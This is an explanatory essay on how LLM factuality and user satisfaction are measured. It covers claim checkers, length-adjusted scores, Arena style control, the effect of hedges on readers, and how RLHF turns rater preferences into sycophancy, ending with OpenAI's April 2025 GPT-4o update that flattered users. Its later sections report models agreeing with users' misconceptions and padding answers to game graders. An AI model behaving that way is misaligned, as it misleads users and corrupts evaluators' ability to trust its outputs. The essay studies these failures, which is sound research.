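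Google DeepMind released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, and by default runs five Google searches per claim before judging it. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took about 28 minutes and $0.49 per reply. SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page. According to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), it can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet seems to match. The checker in their benchmark, *HalluHard*, opens the full pages and PDFs.

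Both groups compared the checkers with human annotators. On 786 claims from biographies, Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore matched the majority verdict of three annotators 70% of the time, SAFE 84% and their own method, BAFE, 89%. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails. The annotators could use the whole internet, so FActScore's low figure partly reflects its narrower definition of support. Fan and colleagues used about 120 claims from answers to research questions. Their two annotators agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. SAFE matched the annotators' consensus on 82% of judgements, and the HalluHard checker matched it on 88%.

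Even the better checkers therefore disagree with people on roughly one claim in nine. Random mistakes would mostly affect all models alike, but a checker that often fails to find evidence for obscure facts will penalise whichever model includes more of them, often the one with longer answers.

### Giving credit for saying more

Factual precision has the same weakness as selective accuracy. A model that writes one safe sentence about Marie Curie scores 100%, and a model that declines to answer has no score at all because it made no claims. The 2024 paper that introduced SAFE therefore combined precision with a form of recall. The evaluator chooses a number K, the number of supported claims a reader would want. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

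$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, answer B makes 60, and every unsupported claim is false.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 60 |
| Supported | 19 | 54 |
| False | 1 | 6 |
| Factual precision | 95% | 90% |
| F1@20 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
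| F1@64 | 0.452 | 0.871 |

At K = 20 the two answers nearly tie. At K = 64, B scores almost twice as high as A, even though B contains six false claims and A only one. B leads at every K from 21 upwards, so the ranking depends on whether the reader wanted about 20 facts or more than that, which we can't determine from the answers themselves.

F1@K also sets a confidence threshold for adding another claim, much as a penalty for errors sets one for answering a question. Until S reaches K, the score simplifies to 2S/(T + K). One more claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score if

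$$p > \frac{S}{T+K},$$

which is half the current score. For answer A at K = 64, the threshold is 19/84, or 23%. A developer who optimised for F1@64 would therefore be rewarding the model for adding claims that are probably false. The threshold can never exceed 50% until the answer has K supported claims. After that, a further claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim so far.

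### One error anywhere

A reader who intends to act on an answer may care more about whether it contains any errors. Small chances of error add up, as they did for the 20-claim biographies earlier. At 98% precision per claim, and if errors are independent, a 10-claim answer is entirely correct 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a 50-claim answer 36% of the time. The gap would be smaller if errors tended to occur together in the same answers.

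Measuring the share of replies that contain at least one error penalises length, but measuring the share of claims that contain an error doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports both rates on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, one of which consists of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. HalluHard counts claims for its questions on law, research and medicine, but whole replies for programming, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined elsewhere in the same reply. Its average across the four subjects therefore mixes the two kinds of rate.

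### How much precision falls with length

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and scored the results with BAFE. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

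Longer answers were slightly less accurate per claim, but they contained many more errors. If claims increase in proportion to words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, and nearly five times as many true ones. Even if accuracy per claim had not fallen, the longer biography would have had five times as many of each.

On the same assumption, the 400 additional words were about 89.5% accurate, or 8.5 true claims for every false one. The longer biography is therefore better unless a false claim does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. This comparison favors the longer biography because it assumes that the reader wanted the extra facts.

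Some of the decline may come from errors by the checker, BAFE. It disagreed with the annotators on 11% of claims, while precision on biographies fell by only four points. A longer biography has to include more obscure details, for which evidence is harder to find, so BAFE may have rejected a larger share of true claims in longer biographies.

The experiment also tested only one model, GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE, even without web search. When a model makes so few errors in long answers, shortening its answers can't improve precision by much.

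### Why later claims are worse

Zhao and colleagues thought three explanations were plausible. An early mistake might lead to later ones. The model might lose accuracy simply because it has more of its own text to take into account. Or it might use up the facts it knows well and move on to ones it knows less well, which they call facts exhaustion.

If mistakes led to further mistakes, errors would cluster. A claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect had disappeared two claims later. Zhao and colleagues also altered the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue the text. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the second sentence it dropped by only half a percentage point, and across all the text after the first sentence,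 it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

A wrong birth date is a mild test, though, since little else in a biography depends on it. Giving an actor the wrong profession in the first sentence might have led to more errors in the rest. Errors do seem to persist across turns of a conversation. In HalluHard, where each conversation has three turns, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

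To test whether preceding text affects precision, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then, in about 200 words, about their career. They scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section grew longer. At these lengths, the amount of preceding text made no real difference.

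The results of the last test were consistent with facts exhaustion. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 400 words split equally between two parts. Each comparison covered the same parts in the same total number of words, and precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the words were split. For early life and career, for example, precision was 88.3% with the split and 86.0% without it. In the single-topic version, the model had to write twice as much about each part, and the additional material was less reliable.

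The experiment shows that precision depends on how much a model has to write about one subject, as facts exhaustion predicts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly examine what the model knew. If they are right, a request for 500 words will reduce precision only slightly on a subject the model knows thoroughly, but a lot on one where it knows three facts. A developer could also reduce errors by letting the model stop early. This is abstention applied to single claims, and readers can't easily see it because nothing marks the claims left out.

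### More reasoning brings more claims

In the biography experiment, the researchers set the length. Length can also change as a side effect of other settings, and in those cases accuracy doesn't necessarily fall as answers get longer. Fan and colleagues varied how much reasoning two models did before answering legal questions. In the benchmark, models are told to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model attributes to it, which is a much stricter test than whether the claim is true. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

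| Model | Reasoning effort | Distinct references | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 647 | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 798 | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 882 | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 920 | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 734 | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 895 | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
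| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 1,073 | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

Both models gave longer and more detailed answers as reasoning increased. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell sharply once it reasoned at all, then fluctuated. Claude's rate barely changed, so its number of hallucinated claims rose by 19% as it made more claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer answers create more opportunities for hallucination, which fits Claude's counts. For GPT-5.2, the benefit of reasoning outweighed any harm from the added length.

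The counts understate how much the answers grew. Fan and colleagues checked at most five randomly chosen claims per reply, or 1,500 in all, to limit costs and compare models fairly. A reply with 50 claims therefore counts the same as one with 5. This prevents a model from improving its score by making only a few safe claims, but the score doesn't reflect the total number of errors in the longer reply.

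Web search helped Claude more than additional reasoning did. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 60% to 30% across all four subjects. In most of the remaining failures, the model cited a real source that didn't support its claim.

### What brevity leaves out

Asking for short answers can also reduce accuracy. Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems, reported in 2025 that instructions to be brief made models worse at resisting false premises on its Phare benchmark. It attributes this to the fact that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. If someone asks for a brief account of why Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model has to say that he didn't and perhaps explain where the story comes from, which may not fit in a brief answer.

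Lack of room can't be the whole reason, because a correction can be as short as "He didn't; he was good at it." Perhaps models also interpret a request for brevity as a request to answer the question as asked. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding failures that customers will want to test for, so its result needs independent replication. The biography experiment, in which GPT-4o was most precise at 100 words, doesn't contradict Giskard's result, because none of the prompts contained a false premise to correct.

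Independent evidence from medicine suggests that short answers can have a related problem, missing content. HealthBench Professional is an OpenAI benchmark of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), physicians write a list of criteria for each task, and a grader model adds points for each one the reply meets and deducts points for unsafe content. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a multi-model diagnostic system, grouped the system's replies by length. Those under 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out key details. Replies of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71.

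These averages cover replies to different tasks, so some short replies may have scored badly because their tasks were hard. But factual precision doesn't measure omissions. A reply that names the right drug but leaves out the dose can have a precision of 100% and still be of little use to a clinician.

Extra content can also make an answer harder to use. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, gave chatbots more than 22,000 prompts about public services and compared the replies with official government sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many replies were correct, but that chatbots often gave long answers that made the key facts hard to find or went beyond the information on government websites, which increased the risk of inaccuracy. They also attempted every question and rarely replied that they didn't know.

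Claim-level scoring would not detect that facts were buried, since it counts a true claim the same in the first line as in the ninth paragraph. The study is weaker evidence that length causes errors. In one example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, an error a model can make in a single sentence.

### Charging for length

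A list of criteria rewards length for a simple reason: the more a reply covers, the more criteria it is likely to meet. OpenAI acknowledges this in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, which reports HealthBench scores adjusted for length by a method from the company's earlier paper on HealthBench Professional. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain them, according to

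$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - c \cdot \frac{\text{characters} - 2000}{500}.$$

The penalty c is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hardest questions (HealthBench Hard) and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, on a scale of 0 to 100. It is only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where the models in the card already score about 95, presumably because longer answers can gain few extra points there. These are the results on the main HealthBench set.

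| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.2 Instant has the highest raw score, but the new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, has the highest score after adjusting for length. The adjustment reduces the new model's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8, so length accounts for about two-fifths of the raw improvement. These differences are small. OpenAI also reports the raw scores and average lengths, so readers can check the effect of the adjustment.

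OpenAI set the length penalty by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how many points the extra text added. OpenMFM reports that moving from low to medium verbosity on HealthBench Professional added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, which cancels nearly all of the gain. The penalty therefore treats the text a model adds when told to write more as having almost no value, including any useful warning or dose. It also assumes that extra text raises scores at the same rate for other companies' models and for answers of any length.

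The last assumption looks doubtful at both extremes. Applied literally, the formula gives 14.9 points on HealthBench Hard to a 100-character reply that meets no criteria, not far below GPT-5.3 Instant's 20.2. For very long replies, the length penalty can outweigh the points earned. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a medical model during training. A judge model either checked each criterion separately and added up the points, or read all the criteria and gave a single overall score.

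| Reward during training | HealthBench Hard, raw | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria scored separately | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Compared with giving one overall score, scoring the criteria separately raised both raw scores but lowered both adjusted scores. It also produced answers about twice as long, which met 90% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 73% under overall scoring. Heo and colleagues suggest that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once further details no longer change the overall assessment, while separate scoring keeps rewarding each additional criterion met. They chose overall scoring for their final model.

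At OpenAI's rates, the adjustments on HealthBench Hard imply answers of about 8,700 and 4,400 characters. A straight line estimated from ordinary changes in verbosity may not hold for answers that long, so the adjusted score of 3.8 doesn't mean that the longer answers were almost worthless, though it is still good evidence that much of the raw advantage came from length. The same caution applies to the finished model, KMed-31B. Its raw score of 51.5 on HealthBench Hard is higher than Claude Opus 5's 42.3, but Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the order of models on that test changes after adjustment.

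*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also estimates the effect of length from several verbosity settings, but it adjusts each reply's score separately and gives zero to any reply with a safety-critical error, however short. No adjusted score can fall below zero. The zero for dangerous errors penalizes length a second time, because longer replies have more chances to contain one. If each claim independently had a 0.2% chance of being a safety-critical error, about 2% of 10-claim replies would score zero, compared with almost 10% of 50-claim replies.

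When a benchmark penalizes length, developers can raise their scores by cutting text. The MDIA developers gave their system a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and told it to remove filler but keep every dose, threshold and warning sign. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. On HealthBench Professional, that reduces the length penalty by 4.7 points, which raises the score even if the quality of the content doesn't change.

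## Do people rate longer and more confident answers higher?

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so a long reply earns points there only for content that an expert wanted. Ordinary users have no such list and judge a reply by how it reads and by what they already know, and many asked because they didn't know the answer.

### How companies measure satisfaction

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are the cheapest way to measure user satisfaction, but the people who click them may not be typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users like a reply and 100 are annoyed by it. If 1% of the users who like it and 10% of the annoyed users click, the company receives 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, which is a 47% approval rate for a reply that 90% of users liked.

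Blind votes avoid some of this. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. But a vote only compares two replies, so one can win even if both are wrong, and the voters are whoever chooses to visit the site.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, which should reach people who hadn't come to compare models. Arena leaves out contests in which the user skips the vote, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also found that voters in these chats favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies in the conversation came from a model by the same developer.

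Researchers can also ask people whether they trust a system or want to use it again, though intentions don't always predict behaviour. Continued use is actual behaviour, but people also keep using a product because of habit, price or a lack of alternatives. Someone who never finds out that a system gave them a wrong date also has no reason to stop using it.

Behavioural measures can reward mistakes. Arena ranks agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) partly by signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to do so.

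All of these measures depend on users noticing errors, and there is some evidence that raters don't penalise errors much. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had several qualities scored separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made the language models much better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. The crowd workers may not have known which facts were wrong, in which case rating accuracy separately wouldn't have helped them.

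### Taking length out of a win rate

Researchers first corrected for length on a large scale in AlpacaEval, an automatic test that gives a model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with its own, and the score is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers, but models on the leaderboard then exploited this preference more than the designers expected.

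Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of separate effects:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{strength of the model} + \text{effect of extra length} + \text{difficulty of the instruction}.$$

The length effect levels off for large differences, because going from 100 words to 200 should matter more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. Once the regression has estimated all three effects, setting the length effect to zero and recomputing p gives the length-controlled win rate.

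Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
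| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

A one-sentence change to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard replies from 23% to 64%. The correction for length cut that range from 41 percentage points to 10. It helped much less for the other two models. For GPT-4, the range fell only from 14 points to 12. Either the correction missed part of the length effect, or the concise replies left out something useful.

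The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Arena's ranking did not correct for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favored long answers more than human votes did. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges also put style ahead of factual accuracy in other tests, so their preferences are poor evidence of what people like.

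### How much length shifts human votes

Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, describes the method. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the predicted results fit the votes as closely as possible. Style control adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the chance that model A beats model B is

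$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z \propto \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so an extra 20 tokens gives a z about 17 times as large when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens as when they have 500 and 520. When LMSYS added counts of headers, bold text and lists to the regression, the coefficient γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

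LMSYS scaled the features to make these coefficients comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, then when two models are equally strong, a reply one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time. The same difference in lists raises the chance from 50% to just under 51%. If model A beats model B in 60% of votes with replies one standard deviation longer, it would win about 54% at equal length.

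Longer answers therefore give a model a modest advantage in each vote, but many models on the leaderboard had similar scores, so this advantage changed their order considerably. The table shows overall ranks, which allow ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
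| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, first tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then fell well behind it. The top-ranked model stayed first, so style wasn't the main reason for its success.

For Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting alone made more difference than controlling for length alone, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. Long replies tend to contain more lists, so if a regression includes only one of the two, its coefficient includes some of the other's effect. Adding length to the regression reduced the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. It is hard to tell from votes alone whether people were responding to length or to lists.

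### Is the extra length a bias?

A regression can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful detail. The formula gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient mostly reflects contests in which a model's answer was longer than usual relative to that opponent's. If the model wrote more because the question needed a worked solution, and voters liked the solution, the regression attributes some of their approval to length and removes it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

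Correcting for length can also cause the opposite error, overrating short answers that omit content. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the replies' short length. Limiting how much the length term could explain lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

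*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that both errors arise because nobody has specified how long the reply should be. It reports that, even with length control, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its prompt requested. It proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, much as an open rubric states the penalty for an error. This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a suitable length by itself, which most users need.

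Arena has since changed which corrections it applies. In August 2025, it made the uncorrected ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study why. It still maintained a style-controlled table for text in 2026. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for the two biases it had found in ordinary chats: the model's position on the screen and a shared maker. Scale AI's rival leaderboard controls for factors including length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

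Some of these corrections are safer than others. Position on the screen is unrelated to a reply's quality, so removing its effect loses no information about quality. Loading time doesn't make an answer less correct, but users care about it, so a company that wants to predict satisfaction should keep its effect. Length is the hardest case because the extra text can be padding in one reply and a necessary dose or warning in another. Publishing both the raw and the corrected ranking at least lets readers see how much the correction changes the results.

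### Longer explanations make answers more believable

An experiment can hold the answer fixed and vary only the text around it, which votes on real replies don't allow. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

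In the first part, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. They mostly overestimated how well the models did on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

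In the second part, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations for another 179 participants. The answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or omitted, which left only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more in short explanations than in none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two. Wording also had a strong effect, with "not sure" lowering confidence and "sure" raising it. Both AUROC figures are lower than in the first part, probably because the researchers assigned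 the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so the hedges added noise to the judgments of people who took them seriously.

The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations. This simulation used existing ratings rather than testing a chatbot that hedges accurately, but it suggests that readers can use accurate hedges.

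The experiment measured belief, not satisfaction. A reader can find a long explanation convincing and still wish it were shorter. The models are also old, and few participants knew the subjects, so they fairly represent people who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar and can't check the reply. In the multiple-choice part, participants gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

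### What "I'm not sure, but" does to readers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether an AI's hedging helps people who can check its answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most laypeople would not know, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

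One group saw plain replies. For two other groups, a random half of the replies opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The last two rows of the table use a five-point scale.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
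| Participant's own answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges made people about 9 points more accurate but less keen to use the system. All four differences between the group that saw these hedges and the group that saw none were statistically significant. A company that chose between the two versions by surveying users would therefore have picked the one that left them with more wrong answers about medicine. Impersonal hedges didn't make the system less appealing, but none of their other effects were statistically significant.

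First-person hedges seem to have helped mostly by making participants more cautious in general. The group that saw these hedges got 75.7% right when the reply was hedged and 73.6% when it wasn't, compared with 63.9% for the group that never saw a hedge. Some participants said the hedges prompted them to open the links or search the web.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when it was wrong, so hedging at random would help only if the system was right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points on right replies and raised it by 15 on wrong ones, which puts the limit at about 57%. These estimates are exploratory and imprecise, but they show why an accurate chatbot shouldn't hedge everything. The system in the experiment was right only half the time, and people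 with no AI did best. A system that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should do better on both right and wrong replies.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, well-matched hedges did not make participants' own answers more accurate, probably because they had only their own knowledge to fall back on, while Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. A hedge prompts people to look elsewhere, so it helps most when they have another source to consult.

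How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words used to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences could be due to chance. But the drop to 4% is far larger than any effect Kim and colleagues saw, perhaps because their hedges came at the start of a full reply with sources, which gave readers other reasons to agree. Microsoft now gives first-person hedges as an example in its guidance for designers, but warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with a product's users.

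### Would users leave a chatbot that admits ignorance?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, predicted that people would rate longer and more confident answers higher. His September 2025 essay for The Conversation, which Live Science also published as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, responds to Kalai and colleagues' proposal that models should answer only when their confidence exceeds a stated threshold. Xing argues that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon it. He also expects that estimating confidence for every query would take more computation, and concludes that business incentives discourage companies from fixing hallucination.

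The prediction is plausible because users see every abstention but only some of the errors. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 and got 26 wrong, while o4-mini declined 1 and got 75 wrong. If users noticed one error in ten, gpt-5-thinking-mini would disappoint them about 55 times and o4-mini 8 or 9 times. If they noticed one in five, they would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini only if a noticed error annoyed them more than five times as much as an "I don't know". Abstention and error rates would both be lower on ordinary questions, but users would still see every abstention and only some of the errors.

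Nobody has measured whether users would abandon the model, though, and the 30% is hypothetical. Many chatbot requests, such as rewriting an email, involve no single fact to be unsure of, so a model could decline many obscure factual questions and still abstain on far fewer than 30% of all requests. The closest measurement is Kim and colleagues' survey, where hedging half the replies lowered people's wish to use the system by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. That supports the direction of Xing's claim but not its size. The survey also tested hedged answers, and replies that give no answer may well annoy people more.

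Single sessions can't show how people would react over months. They might get tired of a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance, or they might learn to trust the answers it does give. They are less likely to learn that trust if they rarely discover errors, because then they can't see which errors the chatbot's caution has prevented.

A company could test this by randomly giving some users a more cautious version of the same chatbot and counting how many in each group still use it months later. No such experiment appears to have been published through 2026. Comparing usage before and after a new release is a poor substitute. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was far below its predecessor's, so its users may well get more "I don't know" replies. But the model also changed in many other ways, so even if OpenAI published its usage figures, they wouldn't show how users reacted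 to the abstentions.

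## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained for approval?

A company that knows which replies people like can train its next model to write similar ones. If people like some replies because they didn't notice an error or enjoyed being agreed with, the training also rewards the model for hard-to-notice errors and for agreeing with people.

### From ratings to training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to give each reply a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose, by the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank whole models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the grader, and a penalty usually keeps the language model from changing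 too much. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

This procedure can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model is equally likely to agree or to correct it. Raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, so its score is higher by the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the best trade-off between score and drift multiplies the odds of agreeing by

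$$e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the trained model agrees with the user 55% of the time, matching the raters' nearly even split. At β = 0.1 it agrees 88% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it agrees 98% of the time, so it hardly ever corrects the user.

### Early evidence of a preference for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined which features of a reply people preferred, using comparisons that Anthropic, their employer, had used to train its Claude models. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of human choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best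 predictors, and being truthful also helped, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested prompts about 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic reply, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

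Crowd workers also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they had no reason to feel flattered because they were judging replies to someone else's mistake. Approval can therefore reward false answers simply because raters can't tell they are false.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring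 the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

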